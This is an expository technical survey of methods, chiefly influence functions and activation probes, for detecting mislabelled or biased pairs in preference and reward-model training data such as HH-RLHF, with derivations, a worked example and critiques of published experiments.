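# Using Model Internals to Find Flaws in Preference and Reward Training Data

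## Preference data, reward models and how their labels go wrong

A language model trained only to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Someone labels the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the prompt, responses and labels together form a preference pair. Some labels are wrong, or right for a bad reason, but the model still learns from them. Researchers have begun to look for these flawed labels by examining the gradients, activations and learned features that the pairs produce in a model.

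*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a public dataset that much of this research uses. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked it for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The interface recorded how strongly workers preferred the response they picked, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

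Labels can also come from a language model, or from ratings, where several responses are scored and the best is paired with a lower-scoring one. However the pair was made, "chosen" only means better than the other response in the pair. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that both responses may be correct, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

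### From a choice to a loss function

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on preference pairs and then use it to train another model or to select that model's outputs. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. The loss on a single pair is

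L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected response and r the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Applied to the gap between the scores, it gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the label as recorded, and the minus logarithm makes that probability into a penalty. With a gap of +2 the probability is 0.88 and the penalty about 0.13. Swap the label, and the gap becomes −2, the probability 0.12 and the penalty 2.13. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so a reward means something only next to another reward for the same prompt.

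A swapped label also affects training more than a correct one when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size σ(−gap), which is 0.12 when the reward model scores the response labelled as better two points above the other, and 0.88 when it scores that response two points below. A mislabelled pair can therefore have about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

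Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. Its loss on one pair is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The positive constant β controls how closely training ties the model to that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward, so a response counts as highly rewarded if the model has become more likely to produce it than the reference copy is. The substitution works because the model that best maximises reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference, satisfies r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term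 that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

In both formulas, the label only determines which response is y⁺. Neither formula includes why the annotator chose that response or whether a second annotator would have chosen it too.

### Four kinds of flaw

Plain mislabelling is the easiest flaw to recognise. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found a conversation in HH-RLHF in which a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response talks about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Other labels are arbitrary because the form has no "both are bad" button, so a worker shown two harmful or two useless responses can only guess. Sometimes the annotator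 has no opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. One annotator scored the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

An annotator artifact is a regularity in the labels that comes from how annotators judged, or were asked to judge, rather than from the quality of the responses. The standard example is a preference for longer answers, which look more thorough. Another is flattery, where annotators prefer the response that agrees with the user. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a text sounded and found that this skewed the rate of factual errors annotators perceived in it. Bai and colleagues'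 workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful". Random labeling errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but an artifact biases labels in a consistent direction, so a reward model can learn it as a rule. The result is a reward-model exploit, a feature that raises the score without making the response better.

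Slips and artifacts are harder to separate than those definitions suggest, because inconsistent ratings can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

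Some labels accurately record a preference that the developer does not want the model to learn. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found an example on LMArena, a public site where users compare models' answers. With length held constant, a response that refuses the request wins 31 percentage points less often than one that does not, and the votes often went to toxic content instead. These votes are not mistakes, because the users meant them. A developer who trains on them gets a model that refuses less.

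Finally, a dataset with sound labels can still fail to measure what its makers hoped to learn if the paired responses don't differ in the relevant way. If the two responses in every pair express equally traditional values, for example, the labels can't show whether people prefer secular ones. Movva and colleagues call the ways in which paired responses differ the dataset's "measurable" preferences, and the differences that predict the label its "expressed" preferences. They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, which gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for four answers with diverse values, and they differed in topic and content.

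### Error and honest disagreement

HH-RLHF's reputation for noise owes much to one figure, the roughly 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, where chance would give 50%. The figure comes from some 320 test pairs, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), for instance, reports it as inter-annotator agreement and treats it as a ceiling on how well any method could predict the labels. It is not a ceiling, because Bai and colleagues' own reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), does report agreement among labellers: 72.6% for the people who labelled the training data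 and 77.3% for a separate group. The tasks and workers were different, so the gap between these figures and the 63% does not measure how noisy HH-RLHF is.

Even if the 63% agreement rate were measured perfectly, it would not determine how many labels are wrong. If every pair has a right answer and two raters make mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each rater gets about one label in four wrong. But agreement would also be about 63% if raters never made mistakes and three pairs in four were matters of taste on which people split evenly, in which case no labels would need fixing.

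In datasets with several votes per pair, disagreement seems to come more from taste than from mistakes, at least for open-ended requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after excluding ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The responses are 356 and 53 words long, and it is hard to call a vote for either one a mistake. Yeh and colleagues found much the same in the HH-RLHF pairs on which their own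 annotators agreed least. The usual causes were subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds for the same criterion.

Ordinary reward models don't capture this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on these datasets, the models predicted preferences about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. A method that looks for bad labels by flagging those that go against the majority has the same problem, because it flags both mistakes and minority preferences. Deleting the flagged pairs then removes both from the data.

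### What counts as model internals

Gradients are the internals most directly tied to training. For one preference pair, the gradient of the loss has an entry for every trainable weight, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. The gradient therefore shows how training on the pair would change the model. Influence functions compare the gradient of one training pair with that of a target set, often a few trusted pairs, to estimate how a chosen quantity would change if the training pair counted slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains only a small set of weights added to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but each pair's gradient still has 42 million entries, which the paper compresses to 65,000.

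An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer while it processes text. It reflects how the model represents a response, whether or not training on that response would change anything. Other methods take their vectors from a separate encoder, a model built to turn texts into vectors (embeddings) so that similar texts get similar ones. These vectors are "internals" in a looser sense, because the encoder is not the model that trains on the pairs. A pattern in them is a fact about the dataset, which the trained model may or may not learn. Text embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is partly why Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions.

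A probe is a direction in activation space, or a simple classifier built on one, that tracks a concept or a behaviour. The basic form computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w the learned direction and b a constant. Galatolo and Beloucif took h from the last token of each response and fitted w and b on 500 labelled pairs, so that chosen responses would score near 1 and rejected ones near 0. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs, marking the higher-scoring response as chosen. On HH-RLHF, the probe matched the recorded label 57–62% of the time. Language models prompted to judge the pairs directly matched it 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. So the activations held some usable signal that the models' answers did not. The match rate doesn't show which property the direction tracks, however, and a probe fitted to labels that favour longer responses may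 simply have learned to detect length.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without anyone deciding beforehand what it should find. This small network turns a dense vector into a list of features, sets all but a few of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the original vector from those few. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent a recurring pattern, which a person or a language model can often name by reading the texts that activate it most. Movva and colleagues trained their SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a preference pair, using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Each feature therefore represents a way in which responses differ, such as "uses emojis". The names are guesses, so the researchers had a second language model apply each one to 300 new pairs and kept only those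 that tracked the feature's actual values.

### Checking a flagged pair

Preference datasets don't record which labels are wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a flagged pair is really an error. One solution is to plant errors. Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels in favour of the longer response; in a second experiment they flipped 4.17% in favour of the more flattering one. Since they knew which labels they had flipped, they could count hits and false alarms exactly. But planted errors follow a rule that the experimenters wrote, and the trusted pairs that guided the search for length errors had concise chosen responses. Success therefore shows that a method can find a flaw when it is given examples of the opposite. The score can also understate the method's accuracy, because a genuine mistake already in HH-RLHF counts as a false alarm if the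 method flags it.

Fresh annotation can test a method on the flaws a dataset already has. The same team took the 100 pairs that their method flagged most strongly in the unaltered data, along with 100 random pairs, and had people judge them again. They found 47 mislabelled pairs and 15 ties among the flagged pairs, compared with 13 and 18 among the random ones. The flagged pairs were therefore mislabelled much more often, though 38 of their labels were correct. A new annotator may share the original annotator's preference for longer responses, so re-annotation will often miss preferences that are real but unwanted. The new annotator may also have no preference, just as the original had none. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, reports pairs so ambiguous that even trained annotators struggled to pick a winner. Re-annotating existing pairs also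 cannot reveal a difference that the responses don't contain.

The remaining check is to remove, flip or rewrite the flagged data, retrain the model and compare the results. Flipping a label assumes that the opposite label is right, which is false for a pair that has no right answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods by training the same base model on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. Retraining measures what a developer cares about, but it tests the flagged pairs as a batch and cannot show that any particular one was wrong. Training on less data also changes a model whichever pairs are removed, so the fair comparison is with a model trained after the same number of pairs were removed at random. Yeh and Li scored the results with the language model GPT-4o and a separate reward model. If a scorer like these gives longer responses higher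 scores, a cleaning method that successfully removes that bias from the trained model will look like a failure.

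## Influence functions applied to preference pairs

The surest way to measure a preference pair's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every pair in a dataset of 15,000 would take 15,000 more training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of all those runs from a single trained model. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Applied to preference data, they give each training pair a score equal to the rate at which the loss on the target set would rise if that pair counted slightly more.

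### Deriving the score

Let θ stand for the model's trainable weights and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on pair i. Training on n pairs looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ). Suppose pair k gets a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ_k(θ) instead. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇ℓ_k(θ) = 0

When ε rises slightly above zero, θ has to shift to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

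H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ_k(θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. The target loss L(target) depends on ε only through θ, so by the chain rule it changes at the rate

influence(k) = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(k)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(k) points in the direction that increases the loss on pair k, and training on the pair pushes the weights the opposite way. H⁻¹ rescales that push. In directions where J curves steeply, the other pairs constrain the weights, so one more pair moves them little, while in flat directions it can move them far. The target gradient then converts the movement into a change in target loss. A positive score means that extra weight on the pair raises the target loss, so the pair is harmful for the target set, and a negative score means that it helps. Deleting the pair corresponds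 to ε = −1/n, which reverses the sign of the effect.

The derivation assumes that J has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks meet neither condition, so in practice the score describes a small adjustment around the model's final weights. This is one reason influence rankings can fail to match the results of retraining.

For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient of one pair is

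∇ℓ = −σ( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) · [ ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected) ]

The bracket is the direction in weight space that raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front is the slope of the loss from the previous section. It is close to 1 when the reward model scores the rejected response much higher, and close to 0 when it scores the chosen response much higher. If the chosen response scores 5 points higher, the factor is 0.007, and the pair's influence score is near zero whatever the pair contains. This is reasonable as a forecast, because further training on a pair the model already fits would change the model little. But it is a problem for an audit, because a reward model that has seen a wrong label several times may have fitted it, and the pair that did the damage then gets a score near zero.

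### A worked example

In a simple example, a reward model has only two inputs, the quality and the length of a response, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The model's flaw is that it rewards length. Because the model is linear, the bracket in the gradient is the chosen response's inputs minus the rejected response's. The target set is one trusted pair whose chosen response is one unit better and one unit shorter, a difference of (1, −1). H is assumed to be the identity matrix, so it drops out.

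The target pair's reward gap is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so its factor is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Suppose a training pair's chosen response is half a unit worse and two units longer than the rejected one, (−0.5, 2). This pair has the same gap and factor. The dot product of the two pairs' differences is 1 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 2 = −2.5, so the influence is −0.378 × 0.378 × (−2.5) = +0.356. The table gives the same calculation for four more pairs.

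| Training pair | Difference (quality, length) | Reward gap | Factor | Product with target | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse and longer | (−0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.378 | −2.5 | +0.356 |
| Better, same length | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.269 | 1 | −0.102 |
| First pair with its label flipped | (0.5, −2) | −0.5 | 0.622 | 2.5 | −0.588 |
| Worse and far longer | (−0.5, 8) | 3.5 | 0.029 | −8.5 | +0.094 |
| Worse and shorter | (−0.5, −2) | −1.5 | 0.818 | 1.5 | −0.463 |

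With H set to the identity, the score predicts how one small training step on the pair changes the target loss. A step of size 0.1 on the first pair moves the weights to about (0.98, 0.58) and raises the target loss from 0.474 to 0.511. This increase of 0.037 is close to the predicted 0.036.

The first three rows show what an auditor would hope to see. The pair that labels the long, poor response as better is harmful, the pair that labels the clearly better response as better is helpful, and flipping the bad label produces the most helpful pair. The fourth row shows the problem with confident pairs. Its length difference is four times that of the first pair, but the reward model rewards length so heavily that it already gives the label a high probability, and the score drops to about a quarter of the first pair's. An auditor who intends to flip labels could instead rank pairs by the difference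 between a pair's score and its score when flipped. The factors for a label and its opposite always add up to 1, so confidence cancels out. On this measure, the fourth pair scores 3.21 and the first scores 0.94.

The last row is mislabeled, since the chosen response is worse, yet it looks more than four times as helpful as the correctly labeled pair in the second row. This is because the target pair rewards brevity as well as quality, and the chosen response in the last row is very brief.

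Restoring H changes the sizes of the scores and can change their order. If the curvature of J is four times as large along length as along quality, the first pair's score falls to 0.143 and the second pair's stays the same. The curvature might differ this way because the responses in the dataset differ more in length.

### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

Min and colleagues, whose experiments come next, trained about 42 million weights. The Hessian for that many weights has about 1.8 quadrillion entries and would take seven petabytes to store. The time needed to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its width, so nobody computes H⁻¹ directly for a model of this size.

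*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds its own simplification to three standard ones. First, when the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, as the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are, the average of g gᵀ over the training examples can replace H, where g is the gradient of one example. Second, because this matrix has no inverse when there are more weights than examples, a small positive number λ is added to its diagonal, which is known as damping. Third, the calculation treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between weights in different layers.

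The stand-in is accurate only if the labels are distributed according to the model's predicted probabilities, and wrong labels violate this condition. In the linear example, a pair has weight σ(gap) × σ(−gap) in H but σ(−gap)² in the stand-in. For a pair where the model scores the rejected response two points higher, the weight is 0.105 in H and 0.776 in the stand-in. If many labels are wrong in the same way, they inflate the stand-in's curvature along their shared gradient direction, and multiplying by its inverse then shrinks the influence scores that should reveal them.

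DataInf's own step is to replace the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

( average of g gᵀ + λI )⁻¹ ≈ average of ( g gᵀ + λI )⁻¹

The right-hand side is easy because each inverse has a closed form, (1/λ) [ I − g gᵀ / (λ + gᵀg) ]. With v for the gradient of the target loss, one layer's contribution to the score of pair k becomes

(1/λ) [ (1/n) Σ_i (v·g_i)(g_i·g_k) / (λ + g_i·g_i) − v·g_k ]

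which involves nothing but dot products between gradients. The last term is the score with H set to the identity, and the sum before it corrects for directions that the training pairs have in common. For L layers with D weights each, the exact calculation takes on the order of nD²L + D³L operations and DataInf takes nDL.

Averaging the inverses gives a different result from inverting the average. For the numbers 1 and 4, it gives 0.625 instead of 0.4. Kwon and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, and they recommend the method for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers freeze the original model and train only small added matrices. DataInf's correction is also limited because the fractions by which it shrinks the different directions in a layer add up to less than 1, whereas the exact inverse can shrink many directions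 almost to zero. If the pairs' gradients point in many different directions, DataInf's result is close to the plain dot product.

RoBERTa-large is small enough for influence scores to be calculated exactly, and DataInf's scores agreed with the exact ones more closely than those from the plain dot product or an older iterative method. Kwon and colleagues tested LoRA matrices of rank 1, 2 and 4, and the agreement generally fell as the rank rose. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, for which there are no exact scores to compare with.

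Storage is the other obstacle. One gradient takes up 160 MB in Min and colleagues' setup, so 100,000 pairs would need 15.6 TB. They shuffle the entries of each gradient, multiply each entry by +1 or −1 at random, divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the numbers in each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. When two compressed gradients are multiplied, the products of matching entries keep their sign, while the products of unrelated entries have random signs and tend to cancel, so the result approximates the original dot product. This shrinks each gradient to 256 KB and the whole collection to 24.4 GB. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and scoring took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Detection accuracy hardly changed. Once the gradients are on disk, trying another target set takes very little compute.

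EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of the Hessian. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient for a single token is the product of an input vector and an output-gradient vector, so EK-FAC approximates the layer's curvature from two small matrices, an M × M one for the inputs and a P × P one for the output gradients. This takes far less computation than inverting a matrix of width M × P. The "eigenvalue correction" refits how strongly the loss curves along each direction the two matrices define. Most of the computation happens once per model, and researchers have used EK-FAC on pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The preference-data experiments below all use DataInf or leave the Hessian out.

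### Finding biased labels in HH-RLHF

Min and colleagues ran the clearest test of the method on preference pairs by planting errors that favored longer or more flattering responses. For length, they made the longer response the chosen one in 20% of the pairs. This flipped about a third of those pairs, or 6.56% of all labels. For flattery, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers flipped pairs whose chosen response was less flattering by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels. The models' ratings correlated at 0.56 with those of two researchers, whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other. The reward model was Llama-3-8B, trained for four passes over the data. The target sets came from held-out pairs, 2,629 in which the chosen response was the shorter one and 171 in which it was the less flattering one.

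The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly picked flipped pair scores higher than a randomly picked unflipped one. Chance is 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. The other methods tested were the reward model's confidence in each label, the entropy of its prediction, and two measures of how far a pair's activations lie from those of the target set. The best of these was confidence, at 0.616 for length and 0.585 for flattery.

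These figures are good for ranking pairs but less impressive for cleaning up a dataset. To catch 80% of the length flips, the detector also has to flag about a third of the unflipped pairs, so only roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs are planted errors. To catch 500 flattery flips, it has to flag about half of the unflipped pairs, or roughly 7,300. Some of these flagged unflipped pairs will be mistakes that were already in HH-RLHF, but probably not most.

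The length experiment also lacks an obvious baseline, a detector that counts words. The chosen response is the longer one in every planted flip, but not in a fair share of the unflipped pairs. If the flipped pairs are otherwise typical, ranking by length difference alone would give an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7, which would match or beat every published baseline. Influence would still beat it, presumably because the gradients also carry some information about quality.

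Min and colleagues compared influence functions with two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro. Each judge saw three examples of unbiased choices and then picked the more helpful and honest response in each pair. A judge gives only a yes or no, so Min and colleagues compared the share of planted flips each method caught at the same false-alarm rate. For length, influence functions were ahead of GPT-4o by 5.3% and of Gemini by 25.6%. For flattery, they were ahead by 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help. However, both judges date from 2024 and later models are much stronger, so a 5.3% lead on length is weak evidence for preferring influence functions today. The judges' instructions also didn't mention the bias, so the judges could infer it only from the examples.

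The original, unaltered labels are a harder test. Flipping all 100 of the most strongly flagged pairs would have corrected 47 labels and introduced 38 errors, according to the fresh annotations in the previous section. With the flattery target set, people judged 55 of the top 100 pairs mislabelled and 36 correctly labelled, compared with 33 mislabelled in a random 100. Two of the four annotators co-wrote the paper, but none of the four knew the original labels. Such a list is a good starting point for human review but a poor basis for automatic correction, even though the method should be most accurate on these top 100 of 15,000 pairs.

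Min and colleagues tried automatic correction on the data with planted errors. They flipped the most harmful pairs, retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy. After they flipped 9.84% of the labels, accuracy on pairs with a shorter chosen response rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, higher than the 58.5% they got from the data without planted errors. But those pairs were also the target set used to choose the flips, so a gain was to be expected. On pairs with a longer chosen response, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, rose from about 47% to 49%. It was also 49% with the clean data, which is no better than chance and low enough to suggest that something went wrong in the training or the scoring. In the flattery experiment, accuracy weighted the same way rose from 64% to 70%, a more convincing result, though from only 321 pairs.

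### Correcting a labeller instead of a label

A second experiment by the same team uses influence scores to correct a labeller's rule for choosing between responses. It simulates two labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob, on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeller takes a weighted sum of the four scores and prefers the response with the higher total. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she values correctness most and marks responses down for verbosity. Bob's weights are different, and the researchers tried five versions of them. Bob labels 8,218 pairs and Alice labels 432. Before any correction, Bob's labels match the ones Alice would have given about 73% of the time.

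The procedure trains a reward model on Bob's labels and computes each pair's influence on the loss over Alice's pairs. It then splits Bob's pairs at the median into a more harmful and a less harmful half, and trains a linear classifier to predict which half a pair belongs to from the differences in the four scores. The classifier's weights become Bob's new weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45. Fifty pairs from Alice were enough for the procedure to work. Bob's results got worse when the procedure used distances between activations instead of influence.

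The method would appeal to an auditor because its output describes the labeller, for example by showing that Bob gives too much weight to verbosity, and this could be turned into better instructions. But the simulation favours the method, because Alice and Bob see identical scores for every response and differ only in how they weight them, whereas a real expert may notice an error that the non-expert misses. All five versions of Bob also reward verbosity while Alice penalises it, so the experiment is partly another test of length bias. The reward model trained on the improved labels gained only 2.2% in accuracy.

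### Tracing a change in behaviour to its training data

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used behaviour that had changed during training as the target, instead of trusted labels, and looked for the training examples responsible. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to three Pythia models and Llama-7B, all open models, using about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They first ran SFT on the chosen responses, then trained one copy of each model against a reward model with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose, and another copy with DPO.

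Averaged over the models and the two methods, performance on a test of recognising wrong actions improved by 31%, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and leakage of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed. The changes in stereotype agreement and accuracy came mostly from SFT, and the increase in privacy leakage came mostly from PPO or DPO.

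Li and colleagues traced these changes by applying DataInf to each step with that step's own loss. For SFT this is the language-modelling loss on the chosen response, and for DPO it is the DPO loss. PPO has no fixed loss on preference pairs, so they used the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward model that guides it. The target set pairs the model's answers from before a step with its answers from after it. An auditor using this method needs to know which behaviour went wrong, but not what kind of data caused it.

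The paper gives each step a contribution score, the average influence of all the training examples divided by the largest single influence. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and those for the two largest models ranged from −0.018 to 0.124. Some of these scores fit the models' behaviour, such as Llama-7B's highest, for SFT and stereotypes, and Pythia-6.9B's highest, for DPO and privacy. But DPO's score for truthfulness in Llama-7B is slightly negative. Li and colleagues interpret small or negative scores as a sign that a few examples drove the change. That may be so, but if high scores show that many examples contributed and low scores show that a few did, it is hard to see what score would have been evidence against the method. Dividing by the largest influence also lets a single extreme example shrink the score for a whole step.

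The individual examples are easier to believe. In one, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the chosen response recommends malware. In another, a user asks whether blonde people are stupid, and the chosen response begins by defending some stereotypes. But the researchers picked these examples by hand before looking up their scores. The examples therefore show that the scores can agree with intuition, but not that the method can find such pairs unaided. The researchers did not remove the high-scoring examples and retrain, either. The paper's theoretical argument for using DataInf here is also shaky. It relies on the losses being convex, but they are convex in the model's outputs, and the derivation needs them to be convex in its weights.

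In the paper, an automatic toxicity detector gave the chosen responses in HH-RLHF an average score of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18, and it rated 5.7% of the chosen responses as highly toxic. When both responses in a pair are toxic, the label may correctly point to the milder one. DPO then trains the model to be less toxic, but SFT uses only the chosen response and trains the model to write it. An audit that looks only at labels can miss this problem. Because the same pair can help in DPO and harm in SFT, its influence has to be computed separately for each step.

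### Influence under DPO

Under DPO, the gradient of a pair becomes

∇ℓ = −β σ(−Δ) · [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

where Δ is the implicit reward gap, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The frozen reference model has no trainable weights, so it affects the gradient only through Δ. Otherwise everything works as before, including the low scores for pairs that the model already fits.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) uses this version to study which pairs are worth training on. It sets H to the identity and leaves out the minus sign, so a high score means a helpful pair. The researchers trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, and scored each pair against 3,000 others. They then split the training pairs into thirds by influence, continued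 training on each third separately and measured the results on 300 test pairs.

As expected, training on the least helpful third raised the test loss and led the models to prefer the rejected responses on average. Surprisingly, when models trained on the most helpful third, the test loss fell and then rose again, while the average gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing. The models were becoming extremely sure about some pairs at the expense of many others. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both measures.

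Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of annotators, which makes the target set an imperfect guide to what people want. That explanation doesn't fit UltraFeedback well, because its ratings come from a language model. Whatever the cause, the pairs ranked most helpful by influence may be the ones that most resemble the target set, or that exaggerate what its examples have in common, rather than the cleanest ones.

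Computing the scores took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs and a model of one billion parameters, so the researchers used two substitutes that need no gradients and take only minutes. One is the implicit reward gap Δ, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the target set. Keeping only the pairs with middling values on both measures left 50–64% of the data. Models trained on these pairs beat models trained on all the data, with an average gain of 13.58% in win rate against the SFT model. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate was 77.6% with all the data, 74.8% with a random 64% of it and 84.0% with the selected 64%. Filtering with an external reward model gave 82.7%, so most of the gain was available without using the model being trained. A language model judged all of these comparisons.

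The pairs selected for one model overlapped only partly with those selected for another, and the overlap was larger within a model family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a preference pair depends on the model. This is useful for choosing training data, but it calls for caution when looking for labeling mistakes, because whether a label is wrong does not depend on the model. A pair that harms one model and helps another may be correctly labeled but too difficult for the first or redundant for the second.

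### The auditor must already suspect the flaw

When Min and colleagues replaced the target set in their length experiment with its opposite, pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.202, about as far below chance as it had been above. The ranking still contained the same information about length, but it now placed the planted errors among the most helpful pairs in the data. With both kinds of pairs in the target set, the method still found biased pairs, though less well.

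A target set can also favour more than its maker intended. In one of the four pairs that the length experiment scored as most helpful, a user asks how to become a children's book author. The chosen response only asks the user to be more specific, while the rejected one at least starts to answer. This looks like the last row of the worked example, where a response's brevity outweighs its low quality. A reviewer who reads only the harmful end of the ranking will miss this pair.

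The trusted pairs also have to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues replaced their target set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response had the higher helpfulness score. These pairs targeted the same length bias, but their prompts came from people's real conversations with ChatGPT and their responses from a newer model. The AUC dropped from 0.80 to 0.620, about level with the reward model's own confidence. The size of the trusted set matters much less, since performance levelled off at around 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. A small set can therefore be enough if someone knows what to put in it and draws it from data similar to the training set.

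Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that with a broad target set, one meant to represent good judgement in general, influence largely measures whether the model agrees with the label. Their target set was a random sample of the same data, and the influence scores correlated at 0.67 with the implicit reward gap in one of their models, which an auditor can compute without gradients or a target set. This makes sense, because a pair whose label contradicts what the model has learned has a heavily weighted gradient that points against most of the data. In Min and colleagues' experiment, a similar signal, the reward model's confidence, scored only 0.616 on length bias, while influence with a targeted set scored 0.80. The advantage of influence over methods that need less compute seems to come from the targeting, which requires the auditor to suspect a particular flaw already.

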